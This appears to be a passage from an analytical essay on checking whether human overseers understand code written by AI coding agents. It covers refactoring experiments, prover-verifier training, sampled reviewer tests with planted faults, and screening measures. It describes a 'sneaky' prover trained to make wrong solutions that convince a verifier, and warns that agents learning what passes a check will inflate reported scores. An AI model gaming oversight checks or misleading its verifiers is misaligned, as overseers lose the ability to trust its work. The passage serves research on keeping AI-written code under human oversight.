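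Asking a model for readable code without giving it a score avoids this problem but leaves another. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files (rewrite them without changing what they do) five times in a row to make them more readable. The files came from a teaching collection that already followed good practice, and the researchers also tried versions with meaningless names or no comments. In the unaltered files, the model left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round and 92% in the last. By then the average file had grown from 58 lines of code to more than 73 and from about three methods to six, and had lost nearly all its inline comments. The altered versions ended up with a similar structure.

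The model therefore seems to apply a stable standard of readability, except for names. When the prompt emphasised naming, the model renamed things in every round and sometimes went back to earlier names. The researchers looked at samples and thought the code had improved, but they did not test any readers. Of the 59,489 unit tests they ran, 1,070 failed. Some of those failures also occurred with the original files because of how the researchers ran the tests, but the pass rate fell slightly with each round, typically because of edge cases such as empty input. Even a rewrite meant only to help readers can change what the code does, so it would invalidate an earlier certificate.

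### Training models to be checkable

Another approach is to reward a model during training for work that others can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became more accurate but also longer and, late in training, largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were correct.

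The researchers then trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and the cycle repeats.

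By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the prover had written before it, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a "legibility tax". The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for the verifier to check reliably, although the researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. This is a reason to be wary of using an LLM judge as capable as the model that wrote the code.

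In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by training one model to solve problems and another to translate the solutions into a form a verifier can check, keeping the same answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the older method. They used small, old models and did not test the translations on people, so the experiment shows only that a model can rewrite solutions for a verifier with almost no loss of accuracy.

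Neither group tested code. A laboratory could copy the idea by having one agent write a working program and another rewrite it for reviewers. But the rewrite would be harder to check than a translated maths solution, where a computer can compare the final answer before and after translation. A rewritten program has to behave the same way on every input, and the failed unit tests in the refactoring experiment suggest that it won't always do so.

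### A sampled test with independent reviewers

The most promising basis for a certificate is to test people on a random sample of the code it covers. A laboratory could proceed as follows:

1. Draw whole changes at random, with extra ones from code that could do the most damage.
2. Choose reviewers from the group that will oversee the code, leaving out anyone who wrote it or prompted the agent that did.
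3. Ask them to predict what the code will do with particular inputs and settings, then run it to check their answers.
4. Plant faults in some of the changes without saying how many, and record both the faults that reviewers find and the correct lines that they flag.
5. Publish the results with their margin of error.

Sample size limits how strong the claim can be. If reviewers understand 54 of 60 sampled changes, the share of all changes they understand could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%. Even if they understand all 60, they could fail to understand as many as 5% of the remaining changes. To support a claim that they understand 99% of changes, they would have to understand every change in a sample of about 300.

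Choosing a pass mark for the planted faults is harder, because careful readers miss faults in ordinary code too. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that inspections caught a median of 30% of faults, ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. In the one study it cites that compared types of fault, inspectors missed about 29% of calculation errors but 79% of data errors. The reversed division in `scale` is a calculation error, which inspectors usually catch, but mismatched labels may be data errors, which they usually miss.

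Some of the variation comes from how people inspect. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an IBM product in which formal inspections found 82% of all known defects. It also cites research in which reviewers' expertise best predicted the number of defects found. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), one study found that detection dropped sharply when inspectors went from 150 lines an hour to 750. Everyday code review is less formal. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research at Microsoft concluding that reviews there rarely catch deep errors in logic and mainly help to share knowledge and keep code maintainable.

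A reviewer who misses a planted fault may have understood the code but overlooked one line. The test needs a comparison, such as the same reviewers' detection rate on code they know well. If they find 60% of planted faults in the familiar code and 55% in the new code, they probably understand the new code nearly as well, but if they find only 20% in the new code, they probably don't.

Reviewers also need to be tested on how the parts of a program fit together. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave such a test to 16 developers after each had directed a coding agent through three changes to the same project. Half had an interactive map of the project, and the other half had only a chat window. Everyone finished all three changes. The two groups had similar main scores on the test, but those with the map knew more about how the parts were related. With eight people in each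 group, the study could have missed a real difference in the main score, but it shows that a comprehension test on a whole project is practical.

The main obstacle is staff time. In the studies that the literature survey covers, code inspection took between 6.67 and 22 staff-hours per 1,000 lines, averaging about 13. Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day in September. If a change averages 100 lines, inspecting all of them would take about 39,000 staff-hours a day. Inspecting a random sample of 30 changes would take 39 staff-hours, or roughly a day's work for five people, and someone would still have to write the questions and plant the faults.

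*The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents should take over inspection from people entirely, and there is good evidence that they find faults. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted faults, though they rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs when asked to explain their verdicts. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging a change and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The paper says that people and AI together could catch 82.1%. That figure is exactly the average of 64.2% and 100%, so it seems to count people as having found every bug in the first group, which they did by definition. Neither paper's figures can include bugs that nobody noticed.

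AI reviewers could make code safer without helping people understand it better. If the laboratory only wants to catch faults, AI reviewers may be better value than the sampled test. If it also wants people who can decide whether an experiment makes sense, or who would notice if the AI reviewers were wrong, it still has to find out what those people understand.

The sampled test also has limits. It estimates how much of the code people understand, but it can't show that they understand any particular change outside the sample, and the sample may never include a rare, dangerous function. Planted faults may be easier to find than an agent's own mistakes, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. Good results on ordinary code would be weak evidence that reviewers can understand code written to mislead them. The result goes out of date quickly in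 a codebase that takes in thousands of changes a day, so the laboratory would have to keep sampling.

### Screening and false assurance

No laboratory can test people on everything, but quick measures may still help it decide where to look. In the example with 1,000 functions, overseers did not understand 30% of the functions overall, but the share was 63% among those that failed the test (240 out of 380). A team that read only functions that failed would find about twice as many of these problems as a team that read the same number at random. Even if the test were right only 67% of the time, the share among functions that failed would be 47%.

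A busy reviewer will probably skim a function that has passed, so the 60 wrong passes may get less attention than if there had been no test. A visible score can also sway reviewers who do read the code, as the anchoring experiments found. As agents learn what passes, wrong passes will become more common while the reported scores improve.

Screening therefore helps a team that would otherwise pick code to read at random, and harms one that would otherwise read everything. Most teams that rely on coding agents are now closer to the first case, which favours using the weak measures, as long as no one treats a pass as a reason to approve a change. The team should also hide the scores from the agents and the reviewers, and its random sample should include functions that passed.
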